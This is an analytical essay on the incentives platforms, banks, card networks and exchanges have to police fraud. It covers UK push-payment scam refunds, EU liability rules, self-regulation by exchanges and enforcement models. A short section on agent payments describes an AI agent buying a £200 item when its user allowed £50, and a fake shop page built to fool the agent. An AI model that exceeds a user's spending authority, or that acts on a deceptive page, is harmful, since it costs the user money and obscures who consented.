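Like Meta, an AI platform that charges by volume could tolerate more violations from its largest customers, charge suspicious accounts extra or limit how much revenue its safety team may give up. Nobody outside the AI companies seems to know whether any of them does any of these things. A regulator could ask them, and the answers would be more useful than a count of banned accounts.

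Enforcement may cost a model provider with spare computing capacity more per dollar of sales than it costs Meta, which sells ads by auction. If Meta bans a scammer, another advertiser takes the slot, and Meta loses only the difference between their bids. A model provider with spare capacity has no other buyer waiting, so it loses the whole profit on a banned account. If capacity is scarce, the provider can sell the computing time to someone else, and its loss is closer to Meta's.

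The victims also differ in how much the platform depends on them. Meta's users don't pay, but Meta needs their attention, so it would eventually suffer if scams drove them away. The target of an AI agent's phishing email gives the model provider no money or attention. Buyers in an agent marketplace pay, so their complaints should matter more to the marketplace than Facebook users' complaints did to Meta.

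A company can charge by volume without behaving as Meta did. Google also sells ads by auction, but in 2020 it announced that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. That year, Meta's own staff concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

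## Payment fraud after banks had to repay victims

Banks that handle payments to scammers can stop a fraud at the last moment, but for years many had little financial reason to try. In October 2024 the UK made them repay most victims but otherwise left their payments business unchanged. No other country requires such repayment, according to a June 2026 report by Phoebe Seers of Reuters.

The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks the victim into sending the money. A caller might pose as the victim's bank and tell her to move her savings to a safe account, or a seller might take payment for a car that does not exist. Because the victim approves the transfer, it passes the checks that would stop a thief with a stolen password. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026),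 which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

Two firms usually handle each payment. The sending firm holds the victim's account and may lose her as a customer. The receiving firm holds the account the fraudster uses, often in the name of a "mule" who passes the money on. The victim is not the receiving firm's customer, so for that firm the fraud is third-party harm.

### The UK rule

Many large banks already followed a voluntary code. In 2023 its members repaid 68% of what their customers lost, while other firms repaid 17%, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee. The firms that received the payments generally repaid nothing, whether or not they had signed the code.

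Under the new rule, the sending firm must repay an eligible victim, usually within five business days, and the receiving firm pays half the cost. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It applies to Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers, and to CHAPS, which handles large same-day ones.

Firms do not have to repay more than £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The sending firm may also deduct an excess of up to £100, so a victim who loses £90 may get nothing back.

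A firm can refuse to repay a customer who did not take enough care, for example by ignoring its warnings, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about the quality of goods.

### What happened to losses

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms and compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule. After adjusting for seasonal patterns, it found that domestic APP losses were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower under the rule. The table shows its other main measures, some of which use slightly different periods.

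| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses repaid | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to scams using payments abroad, per year | £21 million | £60 million |
| Losses to scams using crypto exchanges, per year | £59 million | £153 million |

The regulator reports a higher repayment rate because it counts only claims that firms accept as falling under the rule. In the first 18 months, consumers made about 438,300 claims and firms accepted 301,500 of them. Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money in the accepted cases (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The 65% figure would be a better guide for a victim who doesn't know the exclusions.

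Most firms added monitoring of their customers' payments, and many set up specialist teams to talk to people in the middle of a scam. Firms also looked harder for mule accounts. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It introduced new detection models and began delaying risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

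The firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because a firm tends to do better after an unusually bad year, and firms with weak controls had easy improvements left to make. But the cuts at the firms that had received the most fraud were very large, and those firms had previously paid almost nothing for harm to other banks' customers.

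Publicity seems to have had much less effect. From October 2023 the regulator also published figures comparing how well the largest banking groups handled APP fraud. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the poor performers, and firms mostly used the figures to compare themselves with rivals. This counts against the idea that reputation alone will make platforms police themselves, since banks' customers can switch and had official figures to guide them.

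### Whether the rule caused the fall

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes that fraud is falling. It reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance (2026) counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. UK Finance objects that counting by payment date misses scams that victims are slow to discover, such as romance scams, in which victims make an average of 9.7 payments before realising.

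Both sets of figures can be right. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule began, because investment scams can take about 18 months on average to come to light. The significant increase in investment scams that UK Finance reported probably reflects these older payments. Frontier Economics found that the two datasets broadly agreed once it left out investment scams and counted by claim date. Nobody yet knows whether the rule has reduced investment scams, which are among the most damaging.

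Losses had also begun to fall before the rule took effect. They were £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Frontier Economics treats those months as a transition, because the regulator had settled the rule in December 2023 and firms were preparing for it. That is reasonable, but the effect of those preparations is hard to distinguish from a decline that was already under way. UK Finance credited the 2024 drop in cases to better detection technology and public awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. More firms also adopted a service that checks whether the account name matches the one the payer typed, although the service already covered about 90% of transactions.

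On the other hand, losses might have risen without the rule, because online payments were growing and AI was making scams more convincing. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The rule probably reduced domestic scams, judging by the pattern across firms and what they said in interviews, but the 21% does not measure its effect.

Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad were fairly stable until 2023, then almost tripled. Crypto losses grew by a larger amount, though they were rising before the rule and crypto itself was growing. The consumer group Which? (2026) also pointed to a sharp increase in scams using transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule does not cover.

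### Costs and side effects

Repaying victims cost the firms no more in total than before, because the fall in fraud offset the higher repayment rate. They spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. The benefit would be £18 million higher if the rule reduced slow-to-report scams by a similar proportion, and £39 million lower if it caused all of the growth in scams using payments abroad. With both adjustments, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

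None of these totals includes the cost to honest customers whose payments a bank delays or blocks. Before the rule began, the regulator estimated this cost at £6–25 million a year. Subtracting it from the main estimate would leave anything from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million. Frontier Economics found more friction for risky payments but no sign that people were using Faster Payments less. Firms and other interested groups worried that banks would stop serving customers they considered risky. The evaluation found no clear evidence of serious harm so far, but it did not put a figure on closed or refused accounts, and that missing figure remains the largest gap in the case for the rule.

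Some also feared that people would become careless once they expected a refund. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the share has not risen. This is weaker evidence against that fear than it seems, because some firms said it was hard to reject claims on this ground, and in a January 2025 survey only 24% of consumers knew the repayment rule existed.

Firms also use their discretion differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims on the grounds that the victim had not taken enough care, while others refused none for that reason. Firms that had stayed out of the voluntary code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for its members. The regulator relies on figures from sending firms and cannot check them against information from receiving firms, because it has none. Victims can take a refusal to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that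 settles complaints.

Unlike most agent platforms, UK banks lose almost no income when they stop a scam, because consumers seldom pay a fee to send a transfer. The difference may not matter much. The average APP scam over Faster Payments in 2025 took more than £900, so each firm's half of the reimbursement came to about £450. A bank that charged 3% of each payment would lose about £27 in fees by blocking one of these scams. With liability this large, the main cost of enforcement for a percentage-fee platform would probably be the honest business it blocked by mistake.

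### Chargebacks on card payments

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard developed a similar arrangement through their own rules. When a cardholder disputes a purchase, her bank can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Her bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared or gone bankrupt, the merchant's bank bears the loss, so it has a reason to check merchants before accepting them and to drop those that attract too many complaints. The networks have a commercial reason to protect cardholders, who are more willing to use a card if they can get their money back.

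The networks also monitor merchants and their banks, and can penalise those with too much fraud or too many disputes. Visa counts fraud reports and chargebacks together, according to *Payments in 2027*, an article by Ines (2026) for the payment company MMG. If 60 of a shop's 10,000 sales end in chargebacks and banks report another 60 as fraudulent without reversing them, the shop's rate is 1.2%, rather than the 0.6% it would be if only chargebacks counted. A shop can therefore no longer keep its rate down just by refunding customers before they file a dispute.

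Mastercard reportedly plans to combine the two from 1 April 2027 and, where possible, to monitor each small seller on a shared merchant account. Ines could not find Mastercard's own document and left out the reported thresholds because they are unconfirmed. Monitoring sellers separately would matter to marketplaces. If a dishonest seller has 100 disputes on 200 sales but shares an account with honest sellers who make 99,800 undisputed sales, the account's dispute rate is only 0.1%. Separate monitoring would show the dishonest seller's rate of 50%.

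### Making online platforms repay banks

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. About 69% of UK cases and 30% of losses start on online platforms, according to regulator figures cited by Frontier Economics. A social network that shows a scam ad pays nothing under the UK rule.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would change this in some cases. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in November 2025. If a scammer poses as an employee of the customer's bank, the bank must refund the whole loss, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A payment firm without suitable anti-fraud measures is also liable for its customers' losses, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

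Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* explains that the bank can then recover money from an online platform if the platform failed to remove fraudulent content after someone reported it. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A platform that removes every scam ad reported to it owes nothing, even if it makes no effort to find others. If a scammer replaces each ad before anyone reports it, the platform may never have to pay.

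The platform's duty is also to the bank that has repaid the customer, not to the customer. If the bank had good anti-fraud measures and was not required to refund that kind of scam, there may be no repayment for the platform to share. This could be the case for many fake investments. The provision still gives banks, which see the same scams repeatedly, a strong reason to report them to platforms.

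The regulation is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. As of early November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Law firms expect the rules to apply from late 2027. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to its own rule, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

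### When an AI agent pays

Payment rules depend heavily on whether the customer authorised the payment, and an AI agent can make that hard to determine. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy headphones for up to £50. The agent might buy a £200 pair from an honest shop, though the user never agreed to that price. Or it might pay £50 to a fake shop whose web page was designed to fool it. The UK rule protects a consumer whom a scammer deceives into authorising a payment, but in this second case the scammer deceived only the software. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, warns that regulation has not caught up with this risk.

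The bank often lacks the information to settle such a dispute. It may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Visa and Mastercard both have programmes that let an agent pay with a token instead of the customer's card number, but merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange a record of what the customer authorised. EMVCo, a standards body owned by the major card networks, is developing a way to share that record, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The record would help show who made the mistake, but someone would still have to decide who pays for it.

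Asking the customer to approve each purchase would remove much of the doubt. According to *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026), the Council's text of the EU regulation does not let an agent buying at its user's request skip the usual security check by treating the purchase as merchant-initiated. Approval gives the bank better evidence of consent but makes the agent less useful to people who wanted it to shop without them.

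The company that supplies the agent may hold the best evidence, because it can keep both the user's instructions and a log of what the agent did. Yet the UK rule currently divides losses only between the two payment firms, so the supplier owes nothing under it. Receiving banks were in a similar position until 2024, and many improved their controls once they had to pay half. Assigning part of the loss to the supplier might have the same effect, if the supplier can afford to pay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

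## Member-owned exchanges and the case that profit improves enforcement

Stock and futures exchanges policed their users long before online platforms existed. For most of that time, the brokers and dealers who traded on an exchange owned it, wrote its rules and judged one another's conduct. From the 1990s, many exchanges became companies with outside shareholders, a change known as demutualization. Regulators feared that exchanges run for profit would spend less on enforcement. Two economists at the US futures regulator argued that these exchanges would spend more, because brokers had never had much reason to investigate one another.

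### How brokers came to police one another

Organised futures trading in the United States began in 1848 with the Chicago Board of Trade, which regulated itself with some state oversight and no federal oversight (Keaveny, 2005, *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation*). Stock exchanges developed similarly. Oesterle (2000) counts 21 securities exchanges in the country before 1934, all controlled by their members and most non-profit. Only members could trade on the floor, so investors had to hire one. Each of these mutual exchanges disciplined its members to some extent, because investors would not send orders to a market with a bad reputation.

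Investors needed some protection because they could not see what happened on the trading floor. If a customer orders 10,000 shares at about $20, a broker who expects the order to raise the price can buy shares for himself first, and the customer then pays more. This is called front-running. A broker can also sell a customer's 10,000 shares at $20.10, report a price of $20 and keep the $1,000 difference. Exchanges ban both practices, along with fictitious trades that make a market look busier than it is. Most enforcement cases at US futures exchanges in the decade before 2008 involved these banned practices, according to *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008).

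Members could be strict when misconduct took business from them. In the late 19th century, "bucket shops" were taking customers from members of the Chicago Board of Trade. These shops accepted customers' orders but never placed them on an exchange, and instead bet that the customers would lose. The Board hired undercover detectives, expelled members who were involved with the shops and won a Supreme Court case that let it cut off their supply of prices.

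Federal laws passed between 1922 and 1936 put the exchanges under government supervision but left most of the daily regulatory work to them. An exchange with this role is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The arrangement saved public money. Between 1970 and 1973, futures trading grew by 73% while the federal regulator's staff stayed at 165. When Congress created a stronger regulator in 1974, it gave the exchanges more of the routine checks, under closer supervision.

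Keaveny defends self-regulation but describes a mixed record. In the late 1930s the Chicago Board of Trade expelled Cargill, one of the country's most powerful grain traders, over suspected manipulation of corn prices. But a later federal investigation estimated that fictitious trades made up 10% of trading volume. Another investigation, in 1968, found that customers trading small lots in Chicago paid too much when they bought and received too little when they sold.

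Lawsuits did not always improve enforcement. After Congress gave the federal regulator power to reject exchange rules in 1968, courts began to treat those rules as a guarantee that members would obey them. Exchanges responded by cutting rules. This kind of liability gives an exchange a reason to promise less, whereas liability in Hua and Spier's model depends on the harm done, which an exchange cannot reduce by shortening its rulebook.

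### Three failures

In the early 1990s the Nasdaq stock market belonged to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), whose members included the dealers who set its prices. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those prices lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been 12.5 cents.

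The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded in 1996 that dealers had followed a shared pricing convention and harassed those who broke it, and that the NASD had failed to investigate properly. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Securities firms later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. Because dealers throughout the market profited from the wide gap between their buying and selling prices, a regulator that served them had little reason to narrow it.

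At the New York Stock Exchange, which its members still owned, each stock had a "specialist", a dealer who matched buyers with sellers. If one customer would pay $20.05 and another would accept $20, the specialist was supposed to let them trade with each other. The SEC found that specialists had instead bought from one and sold to the other, keeping the five cents, or had traded ahead of customers' orders. Five specialist firms paid about $242 million to settle these charges in 2004. The next year the SEC charged the exchange with failing to police the specialists, and put the harm to customers between 1999 and 2003 at more than $158 million. The exchange settled and set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulatory work.

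The Chicago Board of Trade drew criticism for how little it punished people it had already charged. On 20 March 1996, trading in its March wheat contract was due to end at 12:01 p.m. Brokers still held customers' orders to buy 61 contracts, or 305,000 bushels, and kept raising their bids because they had found no sellers. According to the exchange's records, two traders sold to them after 12:02 p.m., at $7.00 and $7.50 a bushel, although the price had been $5.30 to $5.35 at the start of that final minute. In a short extra session minutes later, the two traders bought the same quantity back at $5.32. Together they made $587,400. One company on the other side of the trades lost about $300,000.

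The exchange's investigators finished their report in nine days. The exchange charged the two traders, three brokers and a firm with breaking its rules on trading hours. One of the brokers chaired the committee for the wheat pit. All six settled for a letter of reprimand and paid no fine.

In November 1997 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) voted three to two to set these settlements aside. It called a reprimand "little more than a slap on the wrist" and told the exchange to reconsider. The CFTC did not decide whether anyone had traded late. The exchange said that its price records had lagged behind the trading and that it would have struggled to prove a violation, and several traders said they had not heard the closing buzzer. One dissenting commissioner, Barbara Holum, found the settlements reasonable and noted that the exchange had since tightened its closing procedures. Doubts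 about proof are a good reason to accept a smaller fine, but a weaker reason to accept no fine from traders who had made $587,400.

These cases are evidence against the idea that people who understand a market's tricks will stop them if put in charge. They do not show that shareholders would have done better, because there were few shareholder-owned exchanges to compare with the member-owned ones.

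### Why members prefer few investigations

Brokers can gain from weak enforcement even if none of them ever cheats. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows this with a model in which a customer hires a broker and cannot see how well the trade went. If it went well, the broker could report a bad result and keep the difference. The less the customer can rely on the SRO to investigate and fine liars, the larger the share of a good result she must give the broker so that lying is not worth the risk.

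The less often the SRO investigates, the larger that share must be. Brokers compete for customers, but the SRO sets one investigation rate for everyone, so no broker can compete by offering more frequent investigations. A low rate therefore raises all their incomes, much as price-fixing would. The SRO does not cut the rate to zero, because customers who expect too little stop trading.

In the model, the government can change this by threatening to investigate brokers itself. Government investigations cost more than the SRO's, and customers pay for them, so some customers would leave and brokers would lose business. The SRO therefore investigates just enough that the government has no reason to step in.

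The Chicago wheat case only partly fits the model. The SRO in the model investigates rarely but imposes the heaviest fine it can, because a heavy fine does it no harm if nobody lies. The Chicago exchange investigated quickly and then fined none of the six. Members may support harsh penalties in principle and still dislike imposing them on someone they trade with every day.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, add that customers can lose even when an SRO investigates. Its investigations can replace the punishment brokers would otherwise suffer through a damaged reputation, which benefits brokers at their customers' expense.

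### An experiment on the threat of government action

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested whether people respond to a government threat as the model predicts, using an experiment with 168 participants in Prague. In each pair, one participant played the self-regulatory organization (SRO) and the other played the government. In the main version, the SRO and then the government chose to investigate 0%, 32% (low) or 67% (high) of cases. The table shows the payments for each combination of choices, with the SRO's payment first.

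| Government's choice | SRO: none | SRO: low | SRO: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

The SRO gets its best result, 17, if it chooses low and the government does nothing. But if the SRO chooses low, the government does better by choosing low too, and the SRO gets only 10. If the SRO chooses high, the government does best by doing nothing, and the SRO gets 11. The SRO should therefore choose high.

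In this and three other versions of the game, 50–60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome in the last few rounds, compared with 11% if everyone had chosen at random. Participants playing the SRO, who had to think one step ahead, made most of the mistakes. By the end, those playing the government chose the best reply more than 90% of the time.

The result depends on the government knowing what the SRO actually does, since an SRO can announce frequent investigations and then carry out few. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) represented this by having 216 participants choose simultaneously. If the government is going to investigate heavily anyway, the SRO earns 8 by doing nothing and 0 by doing anything else. In 75–85% of pairs in the last few rounds, the SRO investigated nothing and the government did all the investigating. In the main version, the SRO then earned 8 and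 the government 6, although they could have earned 11 and 13.

van Koten concludes that a government needs to supervise the SRO as well as its members, but that light supervision may be enough if it verifies that the SRO does what it announced. The experiments support this only up to a point. Participants saw payments calculated from the model, so their choices show that people respond to those incentives, and not that a real exchange or regulator faces them.

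### Why a for-profit exchange might investigate more

An exchange owned by shareholders has no reason to protect brokers' incomes. Reiffen and Robe extend the 2005 model and find that a shareholder-owned exchange investigates at least as often as a member-owned one.

Suppose a trade yields $0 or $100 with equal chance and only the broker sees which. The broker has $100 of his own. An investigation costs the exchange $10 and always reveals the truth. The customer can trade elsewhere, so she will use this exchange only if she expects at least $30 after paying its fee.

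No broker would report $100 when he had earned $0, so the exchange investigates only reports of $0, and only a share *p* of those. A broker who earns $100 and reports $0 keeps the $100 if the exchange doesn't investigate. If it does, he loses that $100 and the $100 he already had. Lying therefore costs him 200*p* on average, and he will stay honest as long as the customer demands no more than that from a good trade. Half of all trades are good, so she can expect 100*p* per trade before the fee.

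The mutual exchange charges only enough to pay for its investigations. Half of all honest reports are $0, so these cost an average of 5*p* per trade. Its members want to hand over as little as possible, so they choose the lowest rate at which the customer still gets her $30:

100*p* − 5*p* = 30, so *p* = 30 ÷ 95, or 31.6%

The for-profit exchange can keep whatever the customer expects above $30, so its fee is 100*p* − 30. After paying for investigations, its profit is 95*p* − 30, which rises by 95 cents per trade with each percentage point added to *p*. It therefore raises *p* to 50%. At that rate the customer can already demand the whole $100 from a good trade, so more investigations would cost money without raising the fee.

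| Average per trade | Mutual exchange | For-profit exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $0 reports investigated | 31.6% | 50% |
| Fee | $1.58 | $20.00 |
| Cost of investigations | $1.58 | $2.50 |
| Exchange's profit | $0 | $17.50 |
| Broker's income | $18.42 | $0 |
| Customer's income after the fee | $30.00 | $30.00 |

The general formulas follow the same steps. Let *w* be the bad result, *g* the extra amount from a good one, *h* the chance of a good one, *A* the broker's wealth, *c* the cost of an investigation and *u* the customer's minimum. The rates are then:

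Mutual: *p* = (*u* − *w*) ÷ [*h*(*g* + *A*) − (1 − *h*)*c*]

For-profit: *p* = *g* ÷ (*g* + *A*)

The customer is no better off at the for-profit exchange, even though it investigates more. No broker lies at either exchange, and the extra enforcement only moves income from brokers to shareholders. Total income is 92 cents per trade lower at the for-profit exchange because it spends more on investigations. Reiffen and Robe acknowledge this and assume that exchanges convert to for-profit ownership for other reasons.

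Competition also affects the two exchanges differently, leading the mutual exchange to police more and the for-profit exchange to charge less. If the customer could expect $45 elsewhere, the mutual exchange would have to investigate 47.4% of $0 reports to keep her. The for-profit exchange would still investigate 50% but would cut its fee to $5.

Some brokers do cheat in the version of Reiffen and Robe's model where brokers differ in wealth. An exchange can save money by investigating less and threatening larger fines, but poorer brokers cannot pay those fines and so are not deterred. A mutual exchange tolerates their cheating in more situations than a for-profit one does. The difference is small in Reiffen and Robe's numerical example, where both exchanges let poor brokers cheat if more than 88% of brokers are wealthy and both prevent it if fewer than 83% are. When both prevent cheating,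 their investigation rates are also close, at 48% for the mutual exchange and 49% for the for-profit one. The gap in the worked example above is unusually wide.

A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that ownership may matter little because when the public trades more, members earn more commissions and shareholders earn more from fees and market data. That is true but incomplete, because the members in DeMarzo and colleagues' model accept some lost trading in return for a larger share of each trade.

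### When brokers can leave

The brokers in the worked example would accept an average income of zero because they had no better alternative. A real exchange depends on brokers for orders, and the largest brokers can often send those orders to another market.

Suppose brokers could earn an average of $15 per trade elsewhere. The for-profit exchange must then leave them at least that much, so the customer can demand only $70 from a good trade. The exchange needs to investigate only 35% of $0 reports to enforce that payment, and its fee falls from $20 to $5. If brokers could earn $18.42 elsewhere, the for-profit exchange would investigate no more often than the mutual exchange and make no profit.

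US stock trading has spread across many competing venues. The NYSE once handled about 80% of trading in the shares it listed, but by 2019 its group of exchanges had only about 24% of all US share trading, according to Yadav (2019), in *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*. Traders could choose among rival exchanges and around 40 lightly regulated private venues. Yadav argues that no rational exchange would zealously discipline the traders who bring it the most business, and that expelling a trader achieves little if that trader can trade elsewhere the same day.

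An agent marketplace faces the same problem with a popular seller that also lists its agents on rival sites. Meta's leniency towards its biggest advertisers suggests that a profit-seeking company may protect the income of the users it most wants to keep, much as a member-owned exchange protects its members.

### When customers cannot see the enforcement

The for-profit exchange in the example can charge $20 only because customers know that it investigates half of all $0 reports. If they could not tell, it could promise to investigate half, investigate none and save $2.50 per trade.

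A mutual exchange would be even more tempted to break its promise. If it secretly stopped investigating, its members could report every trade as a failure and keep all the money, which would raise their average income from $18.42 to $50 per trade. Reiffen and Robe make this point without the numbers. They add that a for-profit exchange publishes its enforcement budget in its annual report, but customers cannot learn from a budget how many cheats the exchange missed.

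Competition can weaken enforcement when customers are poorly informed. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* (Caglio and Pescatori, 2013) models two for-profit exchanges that compete for trading while investors do not fully know how well each one monitors brokers. The exchanges weaken their enforcement to compete, and the result is worse overall than with a single for-profit exchange. In Hua and Spier's model, by contrast, rival platforms audit more because users can see how safe each one is. Together, the two results suggest that competition improves enforcement only if customers can judge it.

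Most users of an agent marketplace probably know less about its enforcement than professional investors know about an exchange's. Reiffen and Robe suggest that governments check whether an exchange spends what it promised on enforcement, which is close to van Koten's advice. A regulator could do the same for agent platforms, and could also plant rule-breaking test agents to see how many the platform catches.

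### When nobody can collect the fine

In the model, investigations deter lying because the broker has money to lose. If he had no wealth of his own, he would have only the concealed $100 to give back, and both exchanges would have to investigate more often. The investigation rate would rise to 66.7% at the mutual exchange and 100% at the for-profit exchange.

Trading can become impossible if even the stolen money is hard to recover. Suppose the exchange can take back only *F* dollars from a broker who lied. Even if it investigates every $0 report, the customer can demand no more than *F* from a good trade, so she expects *F*/2, less the $5 per trade that investigations cost. She gets her $30 only if *F* is at least $70, whoever owns the exchange. Below that, customers who understood the risk would stay away, and the rest would lose money.

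The anonymous operator of an AI agent may be able to withdraw the money and disappear within minutes, which puts *F* close to zero. Investigations would then deter no one unless the marketplace held a deposit or delayed payment. A for-profit owner would have a reason to require either one if customers would pay more for the protection.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

The for-profit exchange investigates more because customers will pay for honest brokers. If a broker's misconduct harmed only strangers, customers would not pay to prevent it, and neither kind of owner would investigate without outside pressure, as in Hua and Spier's bystander case. If the misconduct also benefited customers, enforcement would drive them away.

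The wheat case shows how this can happen on an exchange. The CFTC warned that late trading excludes people who obey the rules and weakens confidence in the exchange's prices. Farmers and millers who don't trade futures may still use those prices in their own contracts. A misleading price could cost them money, but they pay the exchange no fees and have no business to withdraw from it.

Rival exchanges can also share the benefits of enforcement. When two exchanges trade the same stock, catching someone who manipulates its price helps investors on both. Suppose an investigation would cost $100,000 and save investors $150,000. An exchange with 80% of the trading might gain up to $120,000, while one with 24% could gain at most $36,000 and would not investigate. Reiffen and Robe note that this is less of a problem for rules about how brokers treat their customers, since an exchange with honest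 brokers attracts those customers itself.

Reiffen and Robe attribute this concern to Macey and O'Hara's *From Markets to Venues* (2005). But Macey and O'Hara also argue that profit-seeking exchanges may be better than mutual ones at monitoring manipulation. They are much more pessimistic about the supervision of members and trading practices, where they consider self-regulation for profit "fatally flawed". Reiffen and Robe expect profit to help in this same area. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an exchange would lose more from investors' distrust or from offending the firms that bring it business. A model cannot settle this disagreement, because its result depends on how easily the investors and the firms can leave.

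Yadav would make exchanges and private trading venues liable for oversight failures, so that a venue could no longer leave the cost to its rivals. US courts have long shielded exchanges from lawsuits over their work as regulators, a protection that resembles Section 230. But in 2017 a federal appeals court let investors sue several exchanges over data feeds and other services sold to high-speed traders, because the exchanges had sold these as businesses rather than as regulators.

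## What happened to enforcement after exchanges became for-profit companies

Many exchanges had already converted to shareholder ownership by the time Reiffen and Robe predicted that shareholder-owned exchanges would investigate brokers at least as often as member-owned ones. The Stockholm Stock Exchange converted in 1993. In 1998 Australia's ASX became the first exchange to convert and list its shares on its own market. By October 2006 at least 19 exchanges or their parent companies had listed their shares, according to IOSCO's *Regulatory Issues Arising from Exchange Evolution* (2006). They included the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2002, the Chicago Board of Trade in 2005 and the parent of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2006.

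### What regulators feared

A committee of IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reported that none of its members had tried to stop an exchange from becoming a for-profit company, but most saw risks. A for-profit exchange might relax its listing requirements to attract more companies, spend less on supervision, use its powers against competitors, or use fines to finance the rest of its business. IOSCO pointed out that member-owned exchanges had also felt pressure to relax their listing requirements, because more listings meant more trading for their members. A smaller enforcement budget may also reflect better software that lets fewer people watch the same market, rather than weaker supervision.

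All 15 exchanges and industry bodies that answered IOSCO's questions said that seeking profit did not weaken their incentive to regulate well, and might strengthen it, because they had a lot to lose if investors stopped trusting them. Reiffen and Robe later made much the same argument. But the respondents had an obvious interest in saying so, and exchanges did not strongly object when governments moved their regulatory work to public bodies. A business that thought enforcement brought in customers would probably have fought harder to keep it.

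Fleckner (2006), in *Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads*, expected listed exchanges to be too lenient with themselves and too harsh with their competitors. He doubted that they would regulate too little in general, because their reputation for fair trading was one of their main assets.

### Whether companies' accounts got worse

The main cross-country evidence is about how exchanges supervise the companies they list. These companies pay the exchange, and investors lose money if the companies' accounts are misleading.

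*Regulation takes a back seat to business concerns* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines whether companies' accounts became less reliable after exchanges converted. An earlier version, *The Effect of Stock Exchange Demutualization on Liquidity and Transparency*, describes the method. The researchers counted an exchange as converted only if it had gone public and had many shareholders besides brokers. They matched each of these exchanges with others that had not converted in this sense but operated in places with similar economies, regulation and stock markets. Then they matched companies on the two groups of exchanges by industry, year and market value, and compared how their accounts changed.

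After the exchanges converted, the companies listed on them smoothed their reported profits more than the comparison companies did. For example, a company that made $10 million, $2 million and $12 million in three years might report $8 million each year, which would hide how close it came to a loss. The listed companies also had higher accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid and depends more on managers' judgement. More of them also reported profits just above zero, which suggests that some were reporting small losses as small profits. These changes came from companies already on the exchanges, so an influx of weaker newcomers does not explain them.

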